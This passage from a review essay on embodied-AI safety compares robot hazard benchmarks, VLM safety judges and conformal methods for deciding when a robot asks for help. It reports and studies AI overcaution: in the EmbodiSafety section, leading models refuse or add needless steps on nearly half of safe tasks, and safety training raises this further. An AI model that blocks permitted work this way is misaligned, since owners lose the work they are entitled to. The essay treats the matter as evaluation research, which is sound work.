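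*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the ASIMOV Benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues used for their constitutions. One of its three parts, ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints, contains 164 rule-image pairs. In one pair, the robot may lift at most 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. In another, its gripper has sensitive skin and must not touch anything hot from friction. The model receives a request such as "Point to the items that meet your constraints" and answers with coordinates on the image.

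To score the answers, people drew a box around each object and marked whether it broke the rule. An answer counts as a violation if any of the model's points lands inside the box of a forbidden object, even if the other points are correct. A model that points at nothing therefore gets a perfect score, and Jindal and colleagues did not count how many permitted objects each model left out.

In September 2025, violation rates for models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Breaches of rules about material properties made up 15.4% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's.

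Those last two figures are easy to misread because their column is headed "Violation Rate". The caption describes a distribution of violations, and the arithmetic supports the caption. The benchmark has 31 pairs about material properties, so a violation rate of 15.4% would require 4.8 violations, which is impossible. However, 10 violations out of 65 is 15.4%, and all the other figures listed for the two models also fit a total of 65.

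On that reading, Opus 4.1 broke about 10 of the 31 material rules (32%) and GPT-5 about 13 (42%). Each model broke about 40% of all the rules, so the material rules were not unusually hard. Opus 4.1 broke a larger share of the rules about its gripper's shape and type, about 17 of 37.

"Material properties" may not cover conductivity, though. The benchmark lists fragility, elasticity and whether something is liquid or granular among the properties for models to infer from images. It puts electrical safety under operating procedures, with the example of not touching plugged-in devices.

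Some violations also had little to do with perception. In one example, the image shows a climbing rope that glows and smokes where friction has heated it. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 correctly identified this part of the rope as hot and not to be touched. It then pointed to that part, with the label "hot, smoking rope", because it had misread the request as asking for whatever broke the rule. An arm following that answer would have grabbed the hot rope, so it is fair to count the answer as a violation. But misreading a request is probably easier to fix than failing to recognise heat.

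This may partly explain why a small amount of training helped so much. Jindal and colleagues trained the same model on 200 more pairs with worked answers, which listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and pointed only at the allowed ones. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise pointing at forbidden objects. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the major models in the comparison, and its reasoning was half as long. Its accuracy on a separate test of ordinary pointing did not fall by a statistically significant amount. But the training and test pairs came from the same generator, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of objects and rules.

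### Images that raters agreed on

The pictures came from Imagen, a text-to-image generator. Human raters checked whether each picture contained at least one object that broke the rule, and Jindal and colleagues kept a pair only if at least 80% of the raters agreed. This filter makes the labels more reliable but excludes objects whose appearance misleads people.

Suppose the rule is to avoid metal, and the only doubtful object in the picture is the black-coated turner. The pair won't qualify if the raters all take the turner for plastic, because they will agree that nothing breaks the rule. It also won't qualify if half of them suspect steel, because they won't reach 80% agreement. If the picture also showed an obvious steel pan, the raters would still mark the turner as permitted, which is the same weakness as in the PhysObjects labels. A turner in a generated picture has no core, so nobody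 could check the label against the real material.

The 38.6% is therefore the best model's failure rate on objects that most people can judge by looking. The benchmark provides almost no evidence about hidden materials.

Results from the other two parts of ASIMOV-2.0 suggest that models are worse at recognising hazards in what they see than in written descriptions. In written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When the scenarios were videos, accuracy at recognising the risk was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Opus 4.1, and it fell less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

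### The developer's claims for a newer model

All these models are now at least a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a robot's task while a separate VLA carries out each movement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call it the company's safest model. They report that it outperforms both its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions about physical constraints and at detecting people nearby. ER 2 also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let the robot resume once the area was clear.

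Hansen and Xu also announce a benchmark for models that direct a VLA. It tests whether the model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically feasible and asks a person when something is unclear. A home robot needs all of these abilities, so this looks like a more realistic test than pointing at objects in a picture. But the results are a developer's claims about its own product, and in the announcement Hansen and Xu don't describe the test objects or report how often the model stopped a robot unnecessarily.

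Google DeepMind tells users in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read strictly, that would rule out handling a skewer beside a live toaster.

### The same movement, with and without a hazard

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the actions of robot arms in 51 hazardous scenarios, each paired with a safe version that has a matched scene and the same kind of movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. Many of the electrical scenarios combine something conductive with a powered device, such as a fork with a power strip, a wet cloth with an outlet, or scissors with a live wire.

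Comparing the twins shows whether a robot is avoiding danger or is just clumsy. A robot that drops the fork on the way to the power strip looks safe, even though it was trying to insert the fork. If it completes the dangerous insertion about as often as the safe one, it isn't avoiding the danger. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper or the object reached a position from which harm was imminent, even if the robot then failed at the last step.

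They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then gave them the matching unsafe instructions, which the models had not seen in training. These are some of the results for π0 in simulation:

| Unsafe task | Completed the safe twin | Completed the unsafe twin | Reached the point of imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 47% | 44% | 80% |
| Pouring liquid on electronics | 24% | 18% | 42% |
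| Putting an object on a hot stove | 45% | 46% | 79% |
| Handing a dangerous object to a baby | 71% | 67% | 94% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The other three VLAs showed the same pattern, and training made it worse. Early in fine-tuning, π0 never managed to drop something harmful into a drinking glass. By the end, it did so in 34% of attempts because it had become better at putting things into glasses.

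This result is less surprising given that none of π0's demonstrations showed the robot declining a task. Nobody gave the model a safety rule either, so the test measures how a VLA responds by default to hazards that any adult would recognise. Adding a rule to the prompt might not have changed much, because safety prompts did little to reduce violations in Huang and colleagues' SafeManip audit.

Chen and colleagues repeated five of the task families on a real Franka arm, using an unplugged power strip and replacing the baby with a soft mannequin. Across 100 trials per instruction, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones.

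Chen and colleagues then added refusals to the training data. In these extra demonstrations, the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the area and returns to its starting position. On the real arm, this cut unsafe completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks where the safe and unsafe versions look and sound very similar. They conclude that the models partly learned surface patterns. They don't report a test on hazards missing from the refusal examples, so a robot trained not to put forks into power strips might still insert a skewer.

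### How much the words give away

The other remedy adds a judge, the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B, without changing the VLA. The judge receives the instruction and a camera image, and either lets the arm continue or stops it. It caught every electrical hazard and wrongly stopped only 5% of the safe electrical tasks. But it stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category, and it caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing a gold ring in the bin.

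Chen and colleagues also tested the judge with only part of its input, across all the hazard categories:

| What the judge received | Unsafe tasks it stopped | Safe tasks it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 83% | 14% |
| Text only | 92% | 25% |
| Image only | 24% | 13% |

The judge recognised most hazards from the words of the instruction, and the image mainly helped it avoid false alarms. This is partly expected, since a photograph of a fork beside a power strip doesn't show what the robot is about to do. But the judge's reliance on words makes its perfect score on electrical hazards weak evidence about perception, because an instruction to insert a fork into a power strip names both the conductive object and the powered device. If a person holds out an unfamiliar utensil and says "put this in there", the judge has to get the same information from the image.

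### When the material is written down

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) removed perception from the test by giving language models a written description of a household scene, including each object's material, temperature, wetness and other properties. They then asked the models whether a single action would be safe. The 41 kinds of hazard include putting metal in a toaster and switching on a microwave containing a bowl with a metal spoon in it. Half of the 1,000 test actions were safe.

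| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Electrical hazards recognised | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 100% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 99% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 98% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 94% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 75% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 58% | 88.6% |

The best models hardly ever miss an electrical hazard when the material is given in writing. Gemini 3 Pro got all of them right in this test, but it named the correct material for only 76% of the items in Zhu and Chen's photographs. The two tests used different objects, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that strong models have more trouble recognising steel in a photograph than identifying the hazard of putting it in a toaster.

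Gemini 3 Pro caught nearly every hazard, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the safe actions. Qwen3-32B missed more hazards, yet it had the highest overall accuracy because it rejected only 6.6% of the safe actions.

The correct answers in CAPSafe follow from rules the researchers wrote about object properties. A high score therefore means a model agrees with those rules, and the test can't reveal a rule that is too broad, such as one that would ban a microwave's own metal rack.

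Farag and colleagues also had the models plan 243 whole tasks, such as making breakfast, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Without safety advice, 35.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans both worked and avoided every hazard. When the researchers added three general guidelines to the prompt, including one to check that an appliance suits an item's material, the share rose to 67.5%. When the model was also given safe example plans and a chance to revise its own plan, the share reached 78.2%, the best result in the study.

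The guidelines are a fairly good example of class-level rules. They clearly helped Gemini but did little for Qwen3-32B, whose share of safe and successful plans rose only from 15.6% to 16.9%. So a model that judges single actions very well and is given every material in writing can still fail to apply a rule at the right moment in a long task.

### One scene, two instructions

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a model to judge an instruction by its words alone. Each of its 1,512 generated images of household scenes comes with two ordinary-sounding instructions, one safe and one unsafe. One image shows a living room with a scented candle, a lighter and curtains by the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. A model gets a pair right only if it approves the safe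 instruction and rejects the unsafe one.

Thirteen VLMs, mostly released in 2025, judged both instructions correctly in an average of 24.1% of the pairs. A coin toss for each instruction would get 25%. The models gave the same answer to both instructions in 70% of the pairs, usually approval, so they weren't guessing. On average, they approved 88.1% of the safe instructions and recognised only 30.1% of the unsafe ones.

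On a smaller set of 50 real photographs, with two instructions each, 16 models still failed about half of the pairs, with an average score of 49.4%. The generated images therefore can't fully explain the failures.

Lu and colleagues used another language model to check the explanations that came with the wrong answers. In 78% of the missed hazards, the explanation left out the part of the scene that mattered, such as the curtains. In another 19%, it mentioned that part but not the danger. Explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this suggests that most of these failures happen before the model applies a rule. A rule about keeping flames away from fabric won't help if the model doesn't connect the windowsill with the curtains.

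### Newer models and too much caution

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newest models in *EmbodiSafety* and found almost the opposite problem. Their benchmark has 1,092 "snapshot" tasks with a single image and 540 "trajectory" tasks with a series of frames. The model chooses whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, or proceed with precautions, rather than answering yes or no. In the trajectory tasks, it can also try to recover from a failure or hand over to a person.

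The model must also identify the risk and propose a workable next step. An answer counts as correct only if all these parts are right, although the model needs to list only half of the expected precautions. The last two columns of the table are for snapshots.

| Model | Correct on snapshots | Correct on trajectories | Proceeded when it should have intervened | Did not simply proceed when it was safe |
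|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

The best models rarely ignored a hazard, but they restricted nearly half of the safe tasks, either by refusing them or by adding an unnecessary question or precaution. An owner might soon stop using a robot that asked a pointless question before every second job, even if the robot was safe.

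Part of the gap between 56.1% and a perfect score comes from strict scoring, since Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response for 72.6% of the snapshots. But the model still does much worse than people. When three experts relabelled a sample without seeing the official answers, their majority choice matched the official one for 94.0% of the snapshots.

Models were reckless in GuardianBench but overcautious in EmbodiSafety, and the format of the tests probably matters a lot. EmbodiSafety's list of responses includes questions and precautions, a hint that something may be wrong, whereas GuardianBench offers only "safe" and "unsafe". A trend toward caution in newer models would not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than most of the models in GuardianBench, was the most cautious commercial model in EmbodiSafety. But the two benchmarks have no models in common, so their results cannot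 separate the effect of the format from that of newer models.

Training on safety examples can also make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on 40,000 examples, which raised its score from 20.8% to 44.6% on snapshots and from 7.6% to 24.6% on trajectories. On trajectories, the trained model never simply proceeded when it should have intervened. But it restricted 71.9% of the safe trajectory tasks, up from 10.5% before training.

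### Were any of the objects unseen?

None of these projects reports choosing test objects because they were missing from a model's training data.

| Test | What was new to the model | How it learned the objects' properties | How the researchers counted over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0-Constraints, Jindal and colleagues | Generated images | From the image | They did not count it |
| Safety tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2, Hansen and Xu | Not stated | Not stated in detail | Not stated |
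| HazardArena, Chen and colleagues | The unsafe instructions | From camera images and the object names in the instruction | Success on safe twins, and safe tasks that the judge stopped |
| CAPSafe, Farag and colleagues | Written scenes with common household objects | In writing | Safe actions that the model rejected |
| GuardianBench, Lu and colleagues | Generated images and some real photographs | From the image | Safe instructions that the model rejected |
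| EmbodiSafety, Cui and colleagues | Frames from generated videos | From the frames | Safe tasks where the model did anything but proceed |

A newly generated picture of a fork is new only in a weak sense, because the generator draws forks that look like the ones in its training data. Outsiders also can't check which objects a commercial model saw in training. At best, these results show how models handle new images and new combinations of familiar things.

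New combinations matter for safety. In HazardArena, the VLAs' skills carried over with little loss to unsafe instructions they had not encountered before, and the VLAs showed no caution. It seems reasonable to expect the same with an unfamiliar utensil that is easy to grasp, though nobody has tested this. A VLM's behavior is harder to predict. It might miss more hazards with unfamiliar objects, or it might treat anything strange as dangerous and refuse more often.

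The large gains from training leave the same question open. In GuardianBench, training on 2,418 examples raised the share of pairs that one small model got right from 27.7% to 90.8%, but the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. A more informative experiment would leave a whole class of objects out of the training data, as Beveridge and Nayar did with materials. For example, a designer could train a robot to keep forks and knives away from power strips, then test it with skewers, tuning forks and knitting needles, including some made of plastic.

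Testing for hidden materials would require a different kind of twin, such as two black turners that look identical and come with the same instruction, but one has steel inside and the other is solid plastic. A model could tell them apart from a written description like those in CAPSafe, but a model with only a camera image would get none of these pairs right under GuardianBench's scoring.

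## What should a robot do when it cannot be sure of the material?

A robot holding one of two identical-looking black turners can't tell from a picture whether there is steel inside, but it still has to decide what to do with it. It can use the turner near the toaster, or treat it as conductive and keep it away. It can look again, try another sensor, or ask a person. It can also put the turner down somewhere safe and leave the job unfinished. Sinha and colleagues list how to turn uncertainty into this kind of decision as one of the main open problems for general-purpose robots.

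### When is it worth going ahead?

Let p be the probability that going ahead causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of caution, such as a delay or an unfinished job. Going ahead has an expected cost of pH. If caution always prevents the harm, it costs C whatever the object is made of. So the robot should go ahead only if

pH < C, or equivalently p < C/H

The probability of harm at which a robot should take a precaution depends only on how bad the harm is relative to the precaution. If the harm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, which means accepting about 99 needless precautions to prevent one accident.

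Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 of 10,000 unseen utensils conduct electricity, and that each of those would cause harm in the toaster. The robot's camera software misses 10% of the conductors and correctly identifies 85% of the non-conductors, so it labels 400 conductors and 5,100 non-conductors "not conductive". A utensil with that label has a 400/5,500, or 7.3%, chance of conducting. That is well above 1%, so the robot must not go ahead.

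Suppose the robot also has a second sensor, which misses 2% of conductors and clears 95% of non-conductors. If its errors are independent of the camera's, it misses 8 of the 400 remaining conductors and clears 4,845 of the 5,100 non-conductors. The chance that an object cleared by both sensors is a conductor falls to 8/4,853, or about 0.165%, and the robot may go ahead.

| What the robot knows | Chance that the utensil conducts | Expected cost of going ahead | Cost of caution |
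|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 40% of utensils conduct | 40% | 400 | 10 |
| The camera reports "conductive" | 80% | 800 | 10 |
| The camera reports "not conductive" | 7.3% | 73 | 10 |
| Both sensors report "not conductive", with independent errors | 0.165% | 1.65 | 10 |

The same calculation shows whether a second test is worthwhile. When the camera reading indicates that a utensil is safe, caution carries a penalty of 10. If the robot also checks with the second sensor and is cautious only when that reading indicates danger, the average penalty falls to about 2.6. The extra test is therefore worth doing if it adds a penalty of less than about 7.4, and touching a utensil with a sensor for a second probably adds less than that.

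The answer depends heavily on the cost of harm. If the worst outcome were a tripped fuse costing 100, the threshold would be 10% and the camera's report would be enough. If it were an injury costing 10,000, the threshold would be 0.1% and even two independent sensors would not be enough. Somebody has to choose these costs because the robot can't work them out from its sensors.

### Two sensors and one coating

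The second sensor helps so much because the example assumes that it errs on different objects from the camera. Suppose instead that it misses only conductors that the camera also misses. It still misses 2% of the 4,000 conductors, but all 80 are now among the 400 that the camera missed. If it clears the same number of non-conductors as before, the chance that a twice-cleared utensil conducts is 80/4,925, or 1.6%. This is above the threshold, so the robot must not go ahead, even though neither sensor has become less accurate overall.

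With these numbers, the robot may go ahead only if the second sensor misses at most 48 (12%) of the 400 conductors that the camera missed. An engineer can measure this rate by collecting conductors that the camera misses and counting how many the second sensor also misses. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't show how often both miss the same object.

The coated turner's coating hides the material underneath from both a camera and resistance probes, so the two would often fail on the same objects. An inductive sensor should make different mistakes, so it is a better sensor to pair with the camera, even if the probes are more accurate on ordinary utensils.

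Software can share errors too. Two programs that read the same wrong label provide only one piece of evidence. Tsai and colleagues warn that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed while all relying on the same outdated picture of the scene. They recommend recording where each piece of evidence came from and testing the robot by deliberately corrupting an estimate that several components share.

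### Asking for help, with a guarantee

The expected-cost rule needs a trustworthy probability, but the confidence a language model reports is often wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns the model's confidence scores into a set of possible answers. It uses the model's past errors to make the set large enough to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person. One of their examples is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works like this:

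1. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collected 400 example scenes with known correct answers. For each one, they computed a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
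4. They chose a cut-off q from these scores. In the simplest version, for a target of 85%, q is the 341st smallest of the 400 scores.
5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.92, the robot goes ahead. The guarantee is that

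P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the user accepts, here 15%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee doesn't require a good model, because with a worse one the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions. In the kitchen test, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with one language model, PaLM-2L, and in 86% with GPT-3.5, with about the same planning success. With PaLM-2L, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked.

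However, the guarantee assumes that the scene description is correct. KnowNo can ask which bowl to use because the text describes one as metal. If an object detector had described a painted steel bowl as plastic, the model would have had two plastic bowls to choose from and no reason to mention the hazard. Ren and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also assume that the person answers correctly, which is doubtful for a turner that looks like plastic to people too. An owner who remembers buying it may know about the steel, but a guest probably won't.

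Later systems relax some of these assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to account for what the robot can physically do. The system predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words, and asks a VLM which result matches the instruction or whether none does. If several results remain in the set, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do.

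Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a related method for VLAs. They train a small network to predict how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold by running complete practice tasks and counting failures. In simulation, the robots met their success targets in 11 of 12 settings. For one of the VLAs, asking equally often but at random moments lowered the average success rate from 72.0% to 65.5%, so the network's predictions helped the robot ask at useful moments.

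Those targets were success rates of 35% to 80%, and a failure meant only an unfinished task. A target based on harm would have to be much stricter. Under the statistical test that Liu and colleagues use, with a single candidate threshold, it would take 299 practice tasks without an accident to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks cause harm.

### A new object and an old calibration set

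Conformal guarantees require the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, as if they all came from the same pile. This condition fails when a robot meets a kind of utensil that is missing from its calibration set.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If the original guarantee is 1 − α, and the new distribution differs from the calibration distribution by ρ, the guarantee falls to

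1 − α − ρ

Here ρ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. The paper is about optimisation software, but its reasoning also applies to robots, because a shift of size ρ can't change any event's probability by more than ρ.

For example, suppose coated metal utensils make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of the utensils in a new home, and the two sets are otherwise alike. Then ρ is 0.20, and a 95% guarantee falls to 75%. If the new home contained only kinds of object absent from the calibration set, ρ would be 1 and the formula would give no guarantee, though the robot might still do well.

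A designer can allow for some change in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust version of the method, whose guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. But the designer must choose that distance without knowing what the robot will encounter, and a larger distance generally means larger sets and more questions.

There is some evidence that the guarantee can hold for new objects in practice. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on tasks with keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 tasks with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With help on request, it produced a correct plan in 98.1% of them, above the 95% target. But this was a small grid world where the planner received the name and position of every object as text. Fetching a hydrant there takes the same moves as fetching a ball,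 so the new objects did not create new difficulties for the planner. A coated turner, by contrast, looks familiar but causes a new kind of error.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 40% of utensils conduct, a system could include the right answer for every insulator, leave it out for 37.5% of the conductors, and still reach 85% overall, though all of its errors would be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed when the proportions of the classes changed, because some classes had been worse covered all along.

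The obvious remedy is to calibrate conductors and insulators separately, though each class then needs its own labelled examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separate calibration for decisions whose failures differ in severity, and missing a conductor is far more serious than wrongly flagging a plastic spoon. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested several fixes on three families of image-recognition models. Most improved the average but not the worst classes. Calibrating each class with labels from the new setting helped the worst classes, but it needed many labels and produced large prediction sets.

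Another fix let the models decline to answer, and they avoided the hard cases instead of getting them right. Declining would be good for a robot if it then kept the object away from the toaster. This approach fails with the turner if the model is confident that the turner is plastic, because the set of answers then contains only one and the robot doesn't ask.

### Restrictions that stay in force

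Calibration deals with doubt about a new object. A robot can also be unsure whether something it once knew is still true, as with the half-rinsed paint cloth. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot store each restriction with the object it applies to, the evidence for it, and the new evidence that would lift it, so that the restriction stays in force until the robot has that evidence.

That evidence could be a new observation, a valid confirmation from a person, or a prediction from a trusted physical model. For a wooden spoon that came out of salted water, a moisture reading would be enough. A reliable model of how fast wood dries might also be enough, but the robot having done another job since then would not be. A guest's request to hurry is neither evidence about the spoon nor permission from someone entitled to change the rule.

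Tsai and colleagues apply the same idea to facts that the robot never established, which it should treat as unknown rather than safe. The toaster rule in its earlier form does the opposite, since an object with no label escapes it. A rule-writer can turn this round:

□( Held(x) ∧ ¬KnownInsulator(x) ∧ Appliance(y) ∧ ¬KnownDead(y) → ¬Near(x, y) )

Now the robot must keep x away from y unless it has established that x is an insulator or that y has no voltage on it. The expected-cost rule can determine how certain the robot must be. In the example above, a utensil would count as a known insulator only when the chance that it conducts is below 1%. The camera alone would not provide enough certainty, but two sensors with independent errors would.

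This version would catch the coated turner as long as the robot doesn't accept "looks like plastic" as proof. It would also restrict every new plastic spoon until the robot had tested it. Tsai and colleagues argue for the principle but report no experiments, so nobody knows how many restrictions would accumulate in a real home after a week.

### When the object is already in the gripper

A robot may become unsure of the material only after it has picked the object up, when refusing the task would still leave the object in its gripper. Stopping suddenly may spill a drink, and opening the gripper may drop a skewer onto the heating wires. If a blade is already between the wires, stopping leaves it there. The risk of stopping or letting go therefore depends on where the robot is and what it is holding.

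Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that makes the same delivery twice, once with an empty container and once with a full one. Each time, a person steps into its path. The robot's usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person from the full one. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot starts it earlier. A robot that waits until it is certain of the contents may no longer have a safe way to stop.

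The robot should probably back its arm out the way it came, put the turner on a clear surface, and keep the restriction on it. If a new request arrives in the meantime, the robot should secure what it is holding first. Tsai and colleagues call this *safe non-completion*, meaning that the task fails but nobody gets hurt. They want tests to count it separately from unsafe failures and unnecessary refusals.

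Holding the object also helps, because several sensors that could identify the material work only at close range. A robot could pick up an unfamiliar utensil well away from the toaster, test it there, and approach only if the result is clear. Testing first takes a few more seconds and avoids most of the difficult cases, at least for properties that won't change on the way.

### What caution costs

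A robot that never goes near an appliance will never cause a short circuit there, but it would not be useful enough for anyone to buy. Better sensors make the robot more useful as well as safer. In the worked example, a robot with only the camera would have to be cautious with all 10,000 utensils, although 6,000 of them are harmless. With the second sensor, it can use 4,845 of the harmless utensils and restricts only the other 1,155, or 19%.

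False alarms become a bigger problem when hazards are rare. If only 1% of the objects a robot handles near appliances conduct electricity, and the camera's error rates stay the same, about 94% of its "conductive" reports will be wrong. An owner who checks twenty reports and finds that nineteen were about plastic spoons may well ignore the next one.

Current systems often ask for help or refuse. The best models in Cui and colleagues' EmbodiSafety benchmark restricted nearly half of the safe tasks. When KnowNo sorted toy food on a real table, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. Many of those questions were necessary because Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. Liu and colleagues' simulated robots asked at 21% to 49% of decision points on average, depending on the VLA, and at 66% in the worst setting.

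Overconfident models can make this worse. If a model often gives a wrong answer a high probability and the correct one a very low probability, the calibrated cut-off has to be low enough to include the correct one. Many wrong options then get in too, and the robot asks about nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues found that some versions asked for clarification almost 100% of the time when the VLM reasoned step by step before scoring the options. They got fewer questions at the same target when the VLM first listed what the user might have meant and then scored the options for each meaning.

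Training can also reduce the number of requests for help. Before training, the small language model used by Wang and colleagues produced a request at every step. Ordinary training on the tasks cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for unnecessarily large sets cut it to 9.7%, with the same share of correct plans. Most of the reduction therefore came from improving the model's performance on the tasks. Requests from the trained planner were more frequent with a higher target, at 1.0% of steps when the target was 85% and 13.3% when it was 96%.

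None of these experiments measured what happens when people tire of answering. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers, and Liu and colleagues used a trained policy in place of a human expert. Yuan and colleagues did involve people, but their measure of human effort counted a question the same as a single step of steering the arm. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers too often can overwhelm its supervisors. This is plausible, but they give no data to support it.

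Asking too many questions could make the answers too unreliable to act on, as the worked example suggests. Suppose the camera has cleared a utensil, and the robot asks a person who recognises 95% of conductors and never mistakes an insulator for one. If the person also says it is fine, and their errors are independent of the camera's, the chance that it conducts is about 0.4%, and the robot may go ahead. But if, after weeks of pointless questions, the person half of the time says "fine" without looking, the same answer leaves a chance of about 4%, four times the threshold.

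A robot can ask less if it remembers the answers. Liu and colleagues' robots store each correction from the expert and consult it in similar situations. Over several rounds they succeeded more often and asked less, though they had to recalibrate after each round because the stored corrections changed how they behaved. A household robot could likewise store its owner's answer about a turner, provided it can tell that turner from a plastic one that looks the same.

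## Do rules and learned affordances work better together?

A robot that stores its owner's answer about a turner combines the two approaches. The stored restriction works like a written rule, while the software that later recognises the turner was trained on data. Most recent safety systems also combine them, but differ in which parts people write and which parts are learned from data.

People can write the rules and use data to teach the software to recognize what the words in them refer to. Or they can write the geometric constraints that keep the arm away from danger and let a pretrained model judge what is dangerous, as Brunke and colleagues did. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep their rules in a written library and train a small network to select the ones that apply. The network represents each rule as a point,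 and each combination of task and scene as a boundary with the applicable rules on one side. The robot's planner receives only those rules, however long the library is.

### Training perception through the rules

A rule about keeping sharp objects away from people needs something to decide what counts as close. The usual way to train this is to label many pictures as "close" or "not close", then do the same for every other predicate. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, avoid much of this labelling with a system called NEUPRO:

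1. Experts write rules in logic, for instance that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding a sharp object close to a person.
2. Grounding DINO, an existing model that finds objects by name, locates the objects in a single colour image.
3. A small network gives each predicate a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software multiplies the scores of a rule's conditions and takes roughly the highest result among all the objects the rule could apply to.
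5. During training, it compares this result with a label that records only whether the scene broke the rule, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

Suppose the network scores "holding the scissors" at 0.9 and "scissors close to the person" at 0.8, and the system already records "scissors are sharp" as true. The rule's score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. If the label is "safe", training lowers both of the network's scores, even though only one may have been wrong. It takes more than one picture to tell which, and pictures of the robot holding scissors far from anyone would help.

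The team tested NEUPRO on REASON, their own set of real-robot images with seven kinds of safety check. NEUPRO judged 92% of scenes correctly when it handled all seven together. Qwen3.5, a small VLM, judged 55% correctly, whether or not its prompt included the rules.

That comparison favors NEUPRO, because the VLM had no training on these tasks. An ordinary image classifier, trained on each task separately, averaged about 91% across the seven tasks, compared with about 98% for NEUPRO. So most of NEUPRO's advantage over the VLM probably comes from training, and a smaller part from the rules. Unlike the classifier, though, NEUPRO also shows which rule and which objects led to its verdict.

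Ye, Liu and colleagues tested learned predicates on items and categories that were not in the training data, and report that accuracy stayed high. This is encouraging for predicates such as "close" and "pointing at a person", which depend mostly on position.

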